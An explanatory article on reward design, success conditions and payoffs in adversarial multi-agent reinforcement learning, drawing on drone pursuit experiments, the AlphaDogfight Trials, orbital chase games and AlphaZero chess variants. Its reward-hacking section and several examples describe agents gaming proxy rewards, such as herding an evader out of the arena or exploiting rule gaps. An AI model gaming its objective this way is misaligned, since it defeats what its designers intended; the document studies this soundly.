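# Reward design and success conditions in adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning

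## Games, rewards and what counts as winning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. In adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more such programs learn in the same world with conflicting goals. Researchers have applied it to poker, to video games such as StarCraft and Dota 2, and to drones that chase one another. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey by Wong, Bäck and colleagues, credits the underlying model to Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 and Littman's work of 1994. The designers of any such system must specify which events end a contest, which of those events count as success, and what reward each learner receives.

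### The basic vocabulary

An agent is a program that acts and learns. At each time step it observes the state of its world, or part of it, and chooses an action; the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting position to an ending. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, each shrunk according to how late it arrives:

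G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Learning consists of changing the policy so that the expected return goes up.

The discount factor γ determines how much a late success is worth, and published designs differ widely. Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one drone to catch another in ten-second episodes of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99. A catch one second away is therefore worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of an immediate catch. Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, also used ten-second episodes, but with 500 steps and γ = 0.998, so a catch ten seconds away is still worth about 37% of an immediate one.

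### A pursuit game

The running example is a small chase in which a pursuer and an evader move in a bounded arena under a time limit. An episode can end in four ways: the pursuer captures the evader by coming within a set distance of it, the pursuer leaves the arena, the evader leaves the arena, or time runs out. On capture, the pursuer receives +1 and the evader −1. On a timeout, both receive 0. The base game leaves the rewards for the two exits unspecified. They are harder to choose, and several options are defensible. The example is close to real experiments. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues used the same four endings for two small quadrotors in an arena of 3.6 by 4.8 by 2.1 metres, with capture defined as 10 centimetres between centres.

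Formally, the chase is a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It consists of a set of states (here the positions and velocities of both players and the time left), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the joint action (the actions all players take at that step), and one reward function per player. The pursuer controls only its own part of the joint action, so its expected return depends on both players' policies, and its best policy is defined only for a specified opponent.

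A game is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other's loss, and general-sum when it need not. The capture and timeout rewards defined above are zero-sum. If nobody leaves the arena and γ = 1, the pursuer's expected return is its probability of capture. A discount factor below 1 gives the pursuer a reason to capture sooner, as *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) points out for a chase on a graph of streets. The same discounting gives the evader a reason to delay a capture it cannot prevent.

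Rewards for leaving the arena can make a game general-sum. If the player who leaves receives −1 and the other player receives 0, the payoffs sum to −1. Games also differ in which player they penalize for an exit. In the street game of *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, an evader that reaches an exit has escaped and the pursuers receive −1, whereas in the drone experiments an evader that crosses the boundary has broken a rule and is itself penalized.

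### Best responses, equilibrium and a moving target

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing its own alone. Ding (2026), in the thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the condition for two-player zero-sum games as a pair of inequalities. Let R(μ, ν) be the expected payoff to the first player when it uses policy μ and the second player uses ν. Then (μ\*, ν\*) is an equilibrium if, for every alternative μ and ν,

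R(μ, ν\*) ≤ R(μ\*, ν\*) ≤ R(μ\*, ν).

The right-hand inequality is the useful one for a designer because it guarantees that a pursuer playing μ\* earns at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the evader does, even if no evader did it in training. Exploitability measures how far a trained agent falls short of this guarantee. It is the amount a best-responding opponent gains against the agent's policy compared with equilibrium play.

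Designers seldom have a strong opponent to train against, so they use the learners as each other's opponents. Self-play trains an agent against current or past copies of itself. In a chase the two roles differ, so the equivalent is to train a pursuer and an evader together. In Ding's pseudocode for the simplest version, the two players take turns, each learning a best response to the other's latest policy.

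Each improvement on one side changes the problem the other side has to solve. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) lists this "moving target" among the basic pathologies of multi-agent learning. In Gavin and colleagues' drone training run, the pursuer's return rose as it learned to fly and to catch, dropped sharply once the evader learned to dodge, then recovered when the pursuer found a new strategy. This cycle repeated several times. A falling return in such a run does not necessarily mean that the agent has become worse at anything. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues remove part of the problem by training one side at a time against a frozen opponent pool, a stored set of fixed policies, so the learner faces a stationary task within each stage.

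### Four meanings of winning

Talk of an agent "winning" conflates four things that a designer sets separately. The termination rule determines when an episode stops. The success condition tests whether the state of the game shows that an agent has achieved its task. The pursuer, for example, succeeds when its distance to the evader is below the capture radius. The training reward consists of the terminal rewards for how an episode ends and any shaping rewards added to speed up learning (potential-based shaping is the type with a formal guarantee). The evaluation metric is the measure people use to judge the trained agent, such as its win rate over a thousand episodes.

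The experiment of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues contains a clear case of disagreement. All four endings below stop the episode.

| Ending | Capture? | Pursuer's terminal payoff | Evader's terminal payoff | Win rate credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Yes | up to +10 | −10 | Pursuer |
| Pursuer leaves the arena | No | −10 | 0 | Evader |
| Evader leaves the arena | No | 0 | −10 | Pursuer |
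| Timeout | No | 0 | 0 | Evader |

When the evader leaves the arena, the episode ends without meeting the success condition and the pursuer receives no terminal reward, but the exit still counts as a pursuer win in the win rate. The reward is withheld because the arena limits are deployment constraints, and rewarding one drone for the other's exit would encourage it to drive its opponent into the wall. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, withhold the reward for the same reason. The pursuer's score therefore depends on which definition is used. In one set of five flights with real drones, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues recorded two captures, two exits by the pursuer and one by the evader. The pursuer succeeded in two of these flights under the success condition but won three under the win-rate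 rule.

The learning algorithm also treats the endings differently. After a capture or the learner's own exit, it counts all future reward as zero. It treats an opponent's exit or a timeout as a truncation, which means it stops the episode but adds its own estimate of the reward the learner would have gone on to receive. A pursuer whose opponent flies out therefore gets no bonus, but the estimated future reward from the chase still counts.

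The pursuer's capture bonus shrinks when the two drones close faster than 1.5 metres per second. With the published coefficients, it falls from 10 to about 0.5 at a closing speed of 2.5 metres per second. A capture at that speed still counts as a win, and the evader's penalty is still 10.

The metric can also affect training. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues choose training opponents partly by win rate, giving the learner more practice against those it beats least often. An evader that often leaves the arena by mistake therefore counts as an easy opponent, and the pursuer trains against it less, whether or not the pursuer has learned to catch it. The effect is probably modest, since 70% of the sampling weight is uniform.

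Such definitions matter more when the disputed ending is common, and it can account for nearly all of one side's successes. Gavin and colleagues define the evade rate as the share of episodes in which the evader lasts ten seconds or the pursuer crashes, although training gave the evader no reward for such a crash. In their small arena, the learned evader reached an evade rate of 40.0% against pure pursuit, a classical method that steers straight at the target. Timeouts made up 0.8 percentage points of that and pursuer crashes 39.3. Pure pursuit does not account for walls, so the figure reflects the pursuer's weakness as much as the evader's skill. Against the learned pursuer, the evade rate was 16.5%, including 2.3 points from timeouts.

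### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means raising the specified reward in a way that defeats what the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that the agent actually trains on. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one of these and J₂(π) for its return under the other. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

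J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In one example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is not hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner prefers the two clean rooms.

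In an example from the pursuit game with invented numbers, the true reward is 1 for a capture, and the proxy reward is 1 for a capture or an exit by the evader. Under one policy, the pursuer captures the evader in 60 of 100 episodes, and the evader exits in 5. Under another, the pursuer herds the evader towards the walls, capturing it in 40 of 100 episodes and driving it out in 40. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the average proxy return from 0.65 to 0.80 but cuts the average true return from 0.60 to 0.40.

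Skalse and colleagues proved that safe proxies are very rare. Over all stationary policies (those whose choice depends only on the current state), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The proof represents each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected return is a linear function of these frequencies, so each non-constant reward has a single direction in which return rises fastest. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. For a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

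Hackability in the theorem's sense is far from a guarantee of hacking, as Skalse and colleagues say themselves, because training may never find the offending pair of policies. They also call their definition arguably too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the condition plainly too restrictive and argue that a definition needs a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Their version, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This seems the better test for practical work, since a pursuer that catches its target less often than plain pure pursuit has clearly gone wrong. The stricter definition remains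 useful at the design stage, when there is no trained policy to compare.

### What an opponent adds

Both definitions assume a fixed environment, but in a game the environment includes the opponent, which changes. Against an evader that never leaves the arena, the two rewards in the invented example agree on every pursuer policy, because the disputed ending never happens. If a pursuer can drive the evader out, the rewards disagree on policies that do so. A reward that looked sound at one stage of training can therefore become hackable at the next, even if no one changes it.

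As an opponent trains, it also searches for gaps in the rules, including gaps in the other side's reward. Gavin and colleagues found that an evader quickly learns to fly close to the walls, where the pursuer risks a boundary violation if it follows. The pursuer receives a reward of 10 for a catch and a penalty of 30 for flying out, so, leaving aside discounting and the smaller terms, an attack is worth making only if a catch is more than three times as likely as flying out. Near a wall, the chance of a catch can easily be too low for that. They responded by adding a buffer zone along every wall that penalises only the evader.

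The repair to the evader's reward also affected the pursuer. With the extra term, the evader learned more slowly, and Gavin and colleagues report that the pursuer meanwhile overfitted to a predictable target. Both sides' rewards influence which states an agent learns from, and this can affect its final policy. In the large arena, the trained pursuer caught the trained evader in 66.5% of episodes but a hovering drone in only 20.7%, while pure pursuit caught the hovering drone every time. Gavin and colleagues had taken the levelling of their learning curves as a sign that the pair was approaching a Nash equilibrium. The hovering result is evidence against that, at least as measured by catches, because the evader could have avoided capture much more often by hovering. Their explanation, which they did not test separately, is that the pursuer had probably never encountered a stationary target,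 because the evader in training was always trying to escape, and that without memory of past positions it could not tell that this one would stay still.

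## Choosing the success condition: destroying, disabling, capturing or tagging

A designer who wants one agent to "catch" or "defeat" another has to replace the verb with a test that a computer can run on the state of the game. The pursuit game uses the simplest such test, which is whether the distance between the players has fallen below a fixed radius. Many published games use more demanding tests, in which the pursuer must arrive slowly, arrive with a net facing the right way, or wear down the opponent's health. A learning algorithm searches for any behaviour that passes the test, so seemingly minor details of the test can determine what the agent learns to do.

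### Turning a verb into a test

A success condition can be binary, such as whether a pursuer gets within 10 centimetres of its target, or graded, such as how much damage an agent inflicts. Some games combine the two by keeping a running total and declaring a winner when it reaches a threshold. The running total gives the learner something to improve before it has ever won.

If success depends only on position, a pursuer can succeed by passing through the target at full speed. That doesn't matter in a board game, but it is useless for a spacecraft that has to dock, so some designers also limit relative speed or orientation.

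A success condition can be momentary, needing to be true only once, or held, needing to be true for a set time, either continuously or in total over several contacts. Success can also be final or reversible. Destroying an aircraft removes it permanently and normally ends the episode, whereas a tagged player in a playground game comes back, so the same success can happen many times.

The designer also has to decide who gets credit when an opponent fails on its own, for instance when an evader flies into a wall while the pursuer is still some distance behind.

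The usual success conditions differ in what triggers them and how long their effects last. Destruction is final and often results from accumulated damage. Capture depends on position and sometimes also on speed. Disabling means that the opponent has lost an ability, such as movement, and tagging is a temporary capture.

### Destruction: the AlphaDogfight Trials

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air combat competition, between November 2019 and August 2020. Eight teams took part, including a university research institute, several small companies and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Each team entered a program that flew a simulated F-16 in one-against-one fights, first against programs the organisers had written and later against the other teams' entries.

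Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and Lockheed Martin's entry. No aircraft actually fires. Each one loses health while it is inside a narrow cone that extends from its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second is

(3000 − d) / 2500,

which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. A program wins when its opponent's health reaches zero, which also happens if the opponent drops below a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight is a draw.

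The damage formula includes the distance between the aircraft but not the direction of the attack, so two aircraft that point accurately at each other lose health at the same rate. An attack from behind damages only the aircraft in front. Under the win rule, a program's only reason to avoid a nose-to-nose exchange is therefore the health it loses in return, and a program that lines up slightly earlier than its opponent loses less health.

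Lockheed Martin's agent contained three separately trained policies and a selector that chose between them ten times a second. The three policies learned from different rewards, and the difference is clearest in a head-on approach. The reward for the "control zone" policy includes a term for relative position. In the published formula, this term is about +1 when the agent is directly behind its opponent and pointing at it, and about −1 when these positions are reversed. It is also about −1 in a head-on approach, when the two point at each other.

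The two "shooter" policies have no such term. Their replacement term depends only on how accurately the agent's nose points at the opponent, so its best value is the same from behind and head-on. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on, and attribute this to the missing position term. One shooter earned more reward for damage at close range, and it took positions that did the most damage but exposed it to counter-moves. The other earned the same reward for damage at any range, and it prioritized keeping a position where it could continue to score.

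The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the policies also trained from different starting positions. The shooters always began with one aircraft in the other's damage zone, while the control-zone policy began half of its episodes from random positions. In tests, the close-range shooter did better from head-on starts and the control-zone policy did better from neutral ones. Either the rewards or the starting positions could explain this difference.

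The combined agent finished second in the tournament, behind the entry from Heron Systems, and beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five fights to none. According to Pope and colleagues, the agent took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side in those fights, and exploited the pilot's positioning mistakes. The win rule allows these tactics, and nothing at the top level discouraged them, because the selector's reward closely followed the damage formula and did not include the position term.

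Ending the fight when an aircraft was destroyed also caused a problem in training. A fight often ended soon after the first damage, sometimes one time step later, so the two shooter policies would have had little experience of the situation most important for them to learn. The team therefore multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten while training these policies. This deliberately made the success condition harder to meet than in the competition, but it gave the policies more experience near the moment of success.

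### Capture by distance, with a price on speed

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues test capture by distance alone, but their reward makes a fast capture worth less. They multiply the pursuer's capture bonus by

β = exp(−a · max(0, v − v_safe)),

where v is the closing speed along the line between the two drones, v_safe is a threshold and a sets how quickly the bonus falls. Below the threshold β is 1 and the pursuer receives the full bonus. To illustrate, let a = 1 and let the pursuer close at 2 metres per second above the threshold. Then β = e⁻², and 13.5% of the bonus is left. The experiment itself used a = 3, which would leave about 0.25% at the same excess speed.

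A fast capture earns a reduced bonus and ends the episode, so the pursuer loses the chance to earn a larger bonus by capturing more slowly later. When a fast capture would earn 13.5% of the full bonus, and ignoring discounting and the smaller reward terms, the pursuer does better to brake and try again only if its chance of a slow capture later is above 13.5%. The reduction therefore discourages collisions without forbidding them, and it has little effect in the last moments of an episode, when the pursuer has no time for another attempt.

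The flights with real drones are consistent with the intended effect. In 24 logged captures by the main pursuer, the median closing speed at capture was 0.73 metres per second and the maximum was 1.68, against a threshold of 1.5. The capture at 1.68 would still have earned 58% of the bonus. Earlier in the same chases, closing speeds reached about 2.6 metres per second, so the pursuer could approach faster than it did at contact. This evidence is indirect, because a pursuer that chases from behind at nearly the same speed as its target has a low closing speed anyway, and Sánchez Roncero and colleagues report no training run without the factor.

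The move from simulation to hardware also changed the success condition. The simulator let the drones pass through each other and counted a capture when their centres came within 10 centimetres. Real drones have propeller guards, which can touch before the centres come that close, so the experimenters raised the capture radius to 15 centimetres, which more than tripled the volume of the capture sphere. They also ran each real chase for 12 seconds, compared with 10 in simulation, and at least two captures came after the first 10 seconds.

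Under these conditions, the main pursuer captured its target in 27 of 31 flights, including 10 of 13 against learned evaders. The evader trained with the same method survived 8 of 11 flights against other pursuers. In simulation, with starting positions spread over the whole arena, the pursuer captured learned evaders in only 43% of episodes. The real and simulated capture rates are not directly comparable, because the real flights were few, started from fixed positions, and used the larger radius and longer limit. The extra time probably explains little of the gap, because doubling the limit in simulation raised the capture rate only to 44%.

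Sánchez Roncero and colleagues mainly wanted to compare ways of choosing training opponents. They scored each method by the lower of its pursuer's and its evader's win rates against the final opponents that the other methods had produced. Training against a pool weighted towards difficult opponents scored 0.59, a uniformly sampled pool scored 0.40, and the latest opponent alone scored 0.27. A player also wins when its opponent leaves the arena, so these win rates measure more than skill at capture and escape.

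The pursuer trained against the weighted pool captured hovering evaders less often than the one trained against the uniform pool. The weighted pool scored hovering, circling and figure-eight evaders as a single entry, so a pursuer that did well against the moving ones got less practice against the hovering one. Giving hovering its own entry restored the capture rate in three additional runs.

### Capture when speed is part of the test

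A stricter design includes speed in the success condition, so a fast pass does not count and the chase continues. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) compares both versions in a simulated chase between two spacecraft. The pursuers were feedback rules, which react to the current position and speed, and planners, which simulate many possible sequences of manoeuvres before choosing one. None was a trained reinforcement-learning agent, so the results show how the condition changes what a capable pursuer can achieve, and only indirectly what a learning agent would discover.

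In the most closely balanced setting, both spacecraft had the same thrust and the evader had three quarters of the pursuer's propellant budget. The evader fled directly away at full thrust. When capture depended only on position, the best feedback rule succeeded in 13% of encounters at a capture radius of 5 metres and in 84% at 50 metres. The best planner succeeded in 84% to 88% at every radius. An experimenter's choice of radius would therefore determine whether planning appeared to have a large advantage over feedback or almost none.

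When Eddy and colleagues also required a relative speed of at most 0.5 metres per second, no pursuer captured more than 9% of the fleeing evaders. The planners had a reason to slow down, because the study penalised approaching too fast. But capture was physically difficult, since a pursuer with no advantage in thrust had to close the gap and also match the speed of an evader that had been accelerating away. Adding a speed limit to a capture test may therefore turn a balanced game into one that the pursuer almost always loses, which leaves a learner with few successes to learn from.

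How often the simulation checked for capture also affected the results. It advanced in ten-second steps and normally checked at ten points within each step. When Eddy and colleagues checked only at the end of each step, the capture rates of the feedback rules changed by at most 8 percentage points, but those of the planners fell by up to 69. The planners tended to fly through the target at speed. A spacecraft that crosses a sphere of 10 metres' radius at 4 metres per second is inside it for at most five seconds, so a check every ten seconds can miss it entirely and thus acts as an unintended speed condition.

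A reward like that of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues seems the safer choice when slow contact is desirable but not required, because it still rewards the learner's first clumsy captures. If a fast capture would be a failure, as in docking, speed should be part of the success condition, because otherwise the evaluation will count failures as successes.

### Capture with a net

When the pursuer uses a net, success also depends on its orientation. In the experiments of Gavin and colleagues, the pursuer carries a rigid circular net that turns with it, and a capture occurs when the evader's centre comes within a set distance of the net. The reward has no term for facing the evader, but the geometry of the success condition was enough for the pursuer to learn several manoeuvres. It turned so that the largest possible area of net faced the evader, made catches while rolled by more than 45 degrees,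 and used both sides of the net, which let it catch an evader behind it without turning round.

In the small arena, this pursuer caught the learned evader in 78.8% of simulated episodes, compared with 58.3% for pure pursuit and 37.7% for a more sophisticated classical guidance method. Much of the advantage came from avoiding crashes. The learned pursuer crashed in 14.2% of episodes, and the better classical method crashed in 39.3%. Gavin and colleagues also flew the learned pursuer on a real drone for 28 seconds against a simulated evader, and it made seven catches without crashing.

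*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the task to three pursuers and one evader, in simulation only. When any pursuer catches the evader, all three receive a reward of 10. If a pursuer's body touches the evader, both receive a penalty of 0.1 for each time step of contact, but the episode continues. The small penalty lets a pursuer make contact while it is still learning to bring the net into position. A drone that crashes or exits receives a penalty of 30.

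Gavin and Bronz trained one set of pursuers against a fixed evader that followed a hand-written rule, a second against only the latest learned evader, and a third against a pool of opponents, with half of its episodes reserved for the latest evader. They then tested all three sets against the same evaders for 10,000 episodes per pairing. The table gives results against the strongest evader, which was also trained with a pool.

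| Pursuers' training opponents | Catch | Timeout | Pursuer crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hand-written evader | 3.5% | 11.9% | 84.3% |
| Latest learned evader | 22.5% | 45.0% | 32.1% |
| Opponent pool | 88.4% | 3.4% | 7.7% |

The comparison favours the third set of pursuers, because the strongest evader came from the same training process and they had already faced its predecessors. But they also did best in a test that favoured their rivals. They caught the hand-written evader in 88.1% of episodes, compared with 65.2% for the pursuers trained only against that evader. The tests do not show whether the pool fixed the weakness that hovering had exposed in the earlier single pursuer, because they included no hovering evader.

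This experiment kept the buffer zone along the walls, and the three pursuers learned to exploit the evader's reluctance to enter it. They spread out, pushed the evader towards the edge of its permitted volume, and predicted that it would turn back instead of crossing. The catches met the success condition, but the pursuers' success depended partly on a restriction that a real intruder would not have. Gavin and Bronz call the restricted volume a strong assumption.

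### Tagging and disabling

When a success is temporary, the agent can collect the reward repeatedly, which can change the best behaviour. Suppose a capture in the pursuit game becomes a tag. The pursuer receives +1, the evader returns to its starting point, and play goes on for a minute. To use invented numbers, a pursuer that chases the evader might make three tags in that time, while one that waits beside the starting point might make ten. The test for a tag is the same as for a capture, but the best behaviour is now to wait instead of chase. A designer can remove the advantage of waiting by making the evader immune for a few seconds after it returns, or by requiring the pursuer to go back to its own base between tags.

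Tagging can also make both sides cautious. In a capture-the-flag game, an attacker enters the other side's territory to take a flag and risks a tag on the way. Let a flag be worth 1 and a tag cost the attacker 0.5 (again invented values). If the attacker gets through with probability p, the attempt is worth

p − 0.5(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above one third. If both sides defend well enough to keep the other's chances below that level, each does best by staying at home, and the game ends without a score. Defensive play of this kind need not be a failure of learning. It can be the correct response to the points table, and longer training would then make it more consistent.

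Disabling needs a different test, because an agent's position may not show what it can still do. In the orbital chase, a spacecraft that has used up its propellant can no longer manoeuvre, but under the rules of Eddy and colleagues it still wins if it stays outside the capture radius until time runs out. They note that surviving this way is not permanent escape. Under a disabling condition, the same spacecraft would lose as soon as its tank was empty, and the pursuer could win by provoking it into wasting propellant. If the evader can also disable pursuers, the designer needs to specify the penalty for each loss and whether the remaining pursuers can still succeed.

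An agent may also win by denying the opponent its goal. Eddy and colleagues studied a second game in which a guard protects a point in space from an approaching spacecraft. The guard wins if it captures the intruder or keeps it away until the time limit, and the intruder wins by coming within 50 metres of the point. The designers deliberately made the guard's capture radius smaller, at 10 metres. If it had also been 50 metres, a guard sitting on the point would always win, because any intruder that reached its goal would also be within capture range, and the rules count a tie as a capture.

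The smaller capture radius made the guard's skill matter. When both sides had equal thrust and propellant, an idle guard stopped none of the intruders that planned ahead, the best feedback rule stopped 1%, and the best planner stopped 83%. Against a simpler intruder, two of the feedback rules brought the guard within 35 to 40 metres, which was too far for a capture, and the intruder got through in more than three quarters of encounters. A radius of 50 metres would have counted those approaches as captures, but the guard would not have needed to chase the intruder.

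### When an agent fails by itself

When an agent crashes or leaves the arena, the designer must decide separately how much to penalise it and how much to reward its opponent. The penalty must be large enough that crashing or leaving is never better than losing. Suppose an evader in the pursuit game loses 1 if the pursuer captures it and c if it leaves the arena. When it is cornered and expects capture with probability q, it loses q on average by staying and c by leaving. If c is 0.5, the evader should leave whenever capture is more likely than not. The pursuer then misses the chance to practise the end of the chase, which is the part it most needs to learn.

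At c = 1 the incentive to leave disappears, because even certain capture is no worse than leaving. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues chose this value, setting both penalties to 10. Their evader also earns a small bonus for each step it survives, which favours staying. In the net experiments, the penalty is 30 for a failure and 10 for a capture. This wider margin is useful because, with equal penalties, a learner that slightly overestimates the danger of capture could still choose to leave.

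The results are compatible with this reasoning. The strongest evader in the three-pursuer experiment crashed alone in only 0.3% of episodes against the best pursuers, and one evader left the arena in the 42 real flights by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues. Neither experiment varied the penalty, so they don't show how large the margin should be. A very large margin makes an agent timid near the boundary, which its opponent can exploit.

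Crediting an agent for its opponent's failure can change which strategy is best. Invented results for two pursuers in the pursuit game illustrate this. One chases cleanly, while the other herds the evader towards the walls at some risk of flying out itself.

| Ending | Clean chase | Herding |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Evader leaves the arena | 0 | 0.60 |
| Pursuer leaves the arena | 0 | 0.05 |
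| Timeout | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If a capture is worth +1 to the pursuer, the pursuer's own exit −1 and a timeout 0, the clean chase is worth 0.60. Herding is worth more, 0.60 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.70, if the evader's exit also counts as a win worth +1. If the evader's exit is worth nothing, herding is worth only 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, and the clean chase is far better. With these numbers and partial credit for the evader's exit, herding becomes the better strategy once that exit is worth more than five sixths of a capture.

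The truncation rule of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues falls between the two, since it credits the pursuer with the estimated value of the rest of the chase. Even if that estimate were 0.60, the full value of a clean chase, herding would be worth only 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.46, so the rule keeps herding unattractive in this example.

Withholding the reward is right when the walls exist only because of the laboratory or the simulator. But if the purpose is to clear an area of intruders, an evader's exit achieves it and should count. The AlphaDogfight rules likewise gave a program the win when its opponent broke the altitude floor. The floor stood in for the ground, and a pilot who forces an opponent into the ground has won the fight. Pope and colleagues found that some opponents often caused their agent to break the floor, and took this as a sign that it needed better low-altitude tactics.

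The groups that trained these agents made broadly similar choices about reward, but they differed in how they counted an opponent's failure elsewhere.

| Game | Reward for the opponent's failure | Counted in the results as | Effect on choice of training opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated dogfight, Lockheed Martin's agent | None | A win | Counts as a win |
| Two quadrotors | None | A win in simulation; a separate category in real flights | Counts as a win |
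| One pursuer with a net | None | An evasion if the pursuer crashes; not a catch if the evader does | None, since only the latest opponent is used |
| Three pursuers with nets | None | A separate category | Counts as a full success |

A training method can reasonably use a failure to choose opponents without rewarding the agent for it, because the reward determines what the agent tries to bring about, whereas the selection score determines only whom it practises against. Gavin and Bronz use their version because pursuers learn little from an evader that often crashes, and so should meet it less often.

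The results column matters more when comparing published figures. The strongest evader in the three-pursuer experiment had an evasion rate of 11.9% against the pursuers trained on a hand-written opponent, because only timeouts count as evasions in that study. If pursuer crashes also counted, as they do in the single-pursuer study, the same episodes would give an evasion rate of 96.2%. The choice would have made little difference in the dogfights. Lockheed Martin's agent won 191 of 300 evaluation fights against three test opponents, and only 8 of those wins came from an opponent breaking the altitude floor.

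## Setting the values of a win, a loss, a draw and a timeout

After deciding which endings count as success, a designer must assign a payoff to each ending. If a game can only end in a win or a loss and there is no discounting, the exact payoffs hardly matter, because any payoffs that put a win above a loss rank policies by their chance of winning. They become important when there is a third ending, such as a draw, because the payoff for a draw determines how much risk an agent should take to avoid one. Under discounting, the payoffs also determine which side benefits from ending the game soon.

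### The value of a draw

Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw d. A player who could safely draw is considering an attack that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. The attack is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so the player should attack only if

p > (1 + d) / 2.

| Value of a draw, d | Attack if the chance of winning exceeds | Better choice when an attack wins 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
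| 0.5 | 75% | Draw |
| 0 | 50% | Draw |
| −0.5 | 25% | Attack |
| −1 | 0% | Attack |

At d = −1 a draw is as bad as a loss, so the player risks nothing by attacking. If some attacks end in a draw, the threshold applies to the share of wins among the other attacks.

If a win, a draw and a loss pay w, d and l, playing on for a win or a loss has a higher expected payoff than a draw only when the chance of winning exceeds (d − l) / (w − l). A heavier penalty for losing and a more valuable draw both raise this threshold, so both make an agent more cautious. Gavin and colleagues' single pursuer receives 10 for a catch and −30 for flying out, which puts the threshold at 75% with a timeout worth 0.

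Many football leagues award three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. Risking a loss to try for a win is then worth more than a draw if the chance of winning is above one third, compared with one half when a win earns two points. The extra point also makes the game general-sum, because a decisive match distributes three points and a draw distributes two. Two players who meet twice and trade wins collect three points each, whereas two draws would give them two each. In a single match, the player who is meant to lose would score more by drawing, so this collusion needs repeated matches or some other way to coordinate.

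Any draw value d other than 0 has a similar effect if both players receive it and a win and a loss still sum to zero. At d = −0.5 the players gain by taking turns winning, and at d = 0.5 they gain by agreeing to draw. A designer who wants fewer draws in a zero-sum game can instead penalize one side and reward the other by the same amount. In the pursuit game, a timeout could give the pursuer −0.5 and the evader +0.5. If the pursuer receives −1 for leaving the arena, it should attempt any approach with more than a 25% chance of capture, while the evader gains a direct reason to wait for the timeout.

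### Chess with different rules for a draw

A designer can also change which endings count as wins, losses or draws without changing the payoffs. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games entirely through self-play. They trained it from scratch on classical chess and nine variants, with payoffs of +1, 0 and −1 throughout. In one variant, stalemate, where a player is not in check but has no legal move, is a win for the player who forces it instead of a draw as in classical chess. The other variants change how the pieces move.

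The trained programs then played 10,000 games against themselves in each variant at one second per move, and 1,000 at one minute per move. The table shows the share of draws under classical rules and four of the variants.

| Rule | Draws at one second a move | Draws at one minute a move |
|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 88.2% | 97.9% |
| Stalemate is a win | 86.1% | 97.1% |
| No castling | 84.4% | 96.8% |
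| Pawns may always advance two squares | 71.9% | 89.4% |
| Pawns may move backwards | 91.6% | 99.0% |

Counting stalemate as a win had little effect on the number of draws. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiments, reports that it reduced draws by 2.4% at one second a move and by 0.8% at one minute. The second figure comes from a difference of only eight games. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the 2020 study, concluded that a defender can almost always hold the draw without relying on stalemate. Letting pawns move more freely had a much larger effect, although it left the payoffs unchanged.

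At one minute a move, 31% of the decisive games, or about nine of 29, ended in stalemate. This figure overstates the importance of the new rule. AlphaZero often forced stalemate when it could have given checkmate, because both endings earned the same reward.

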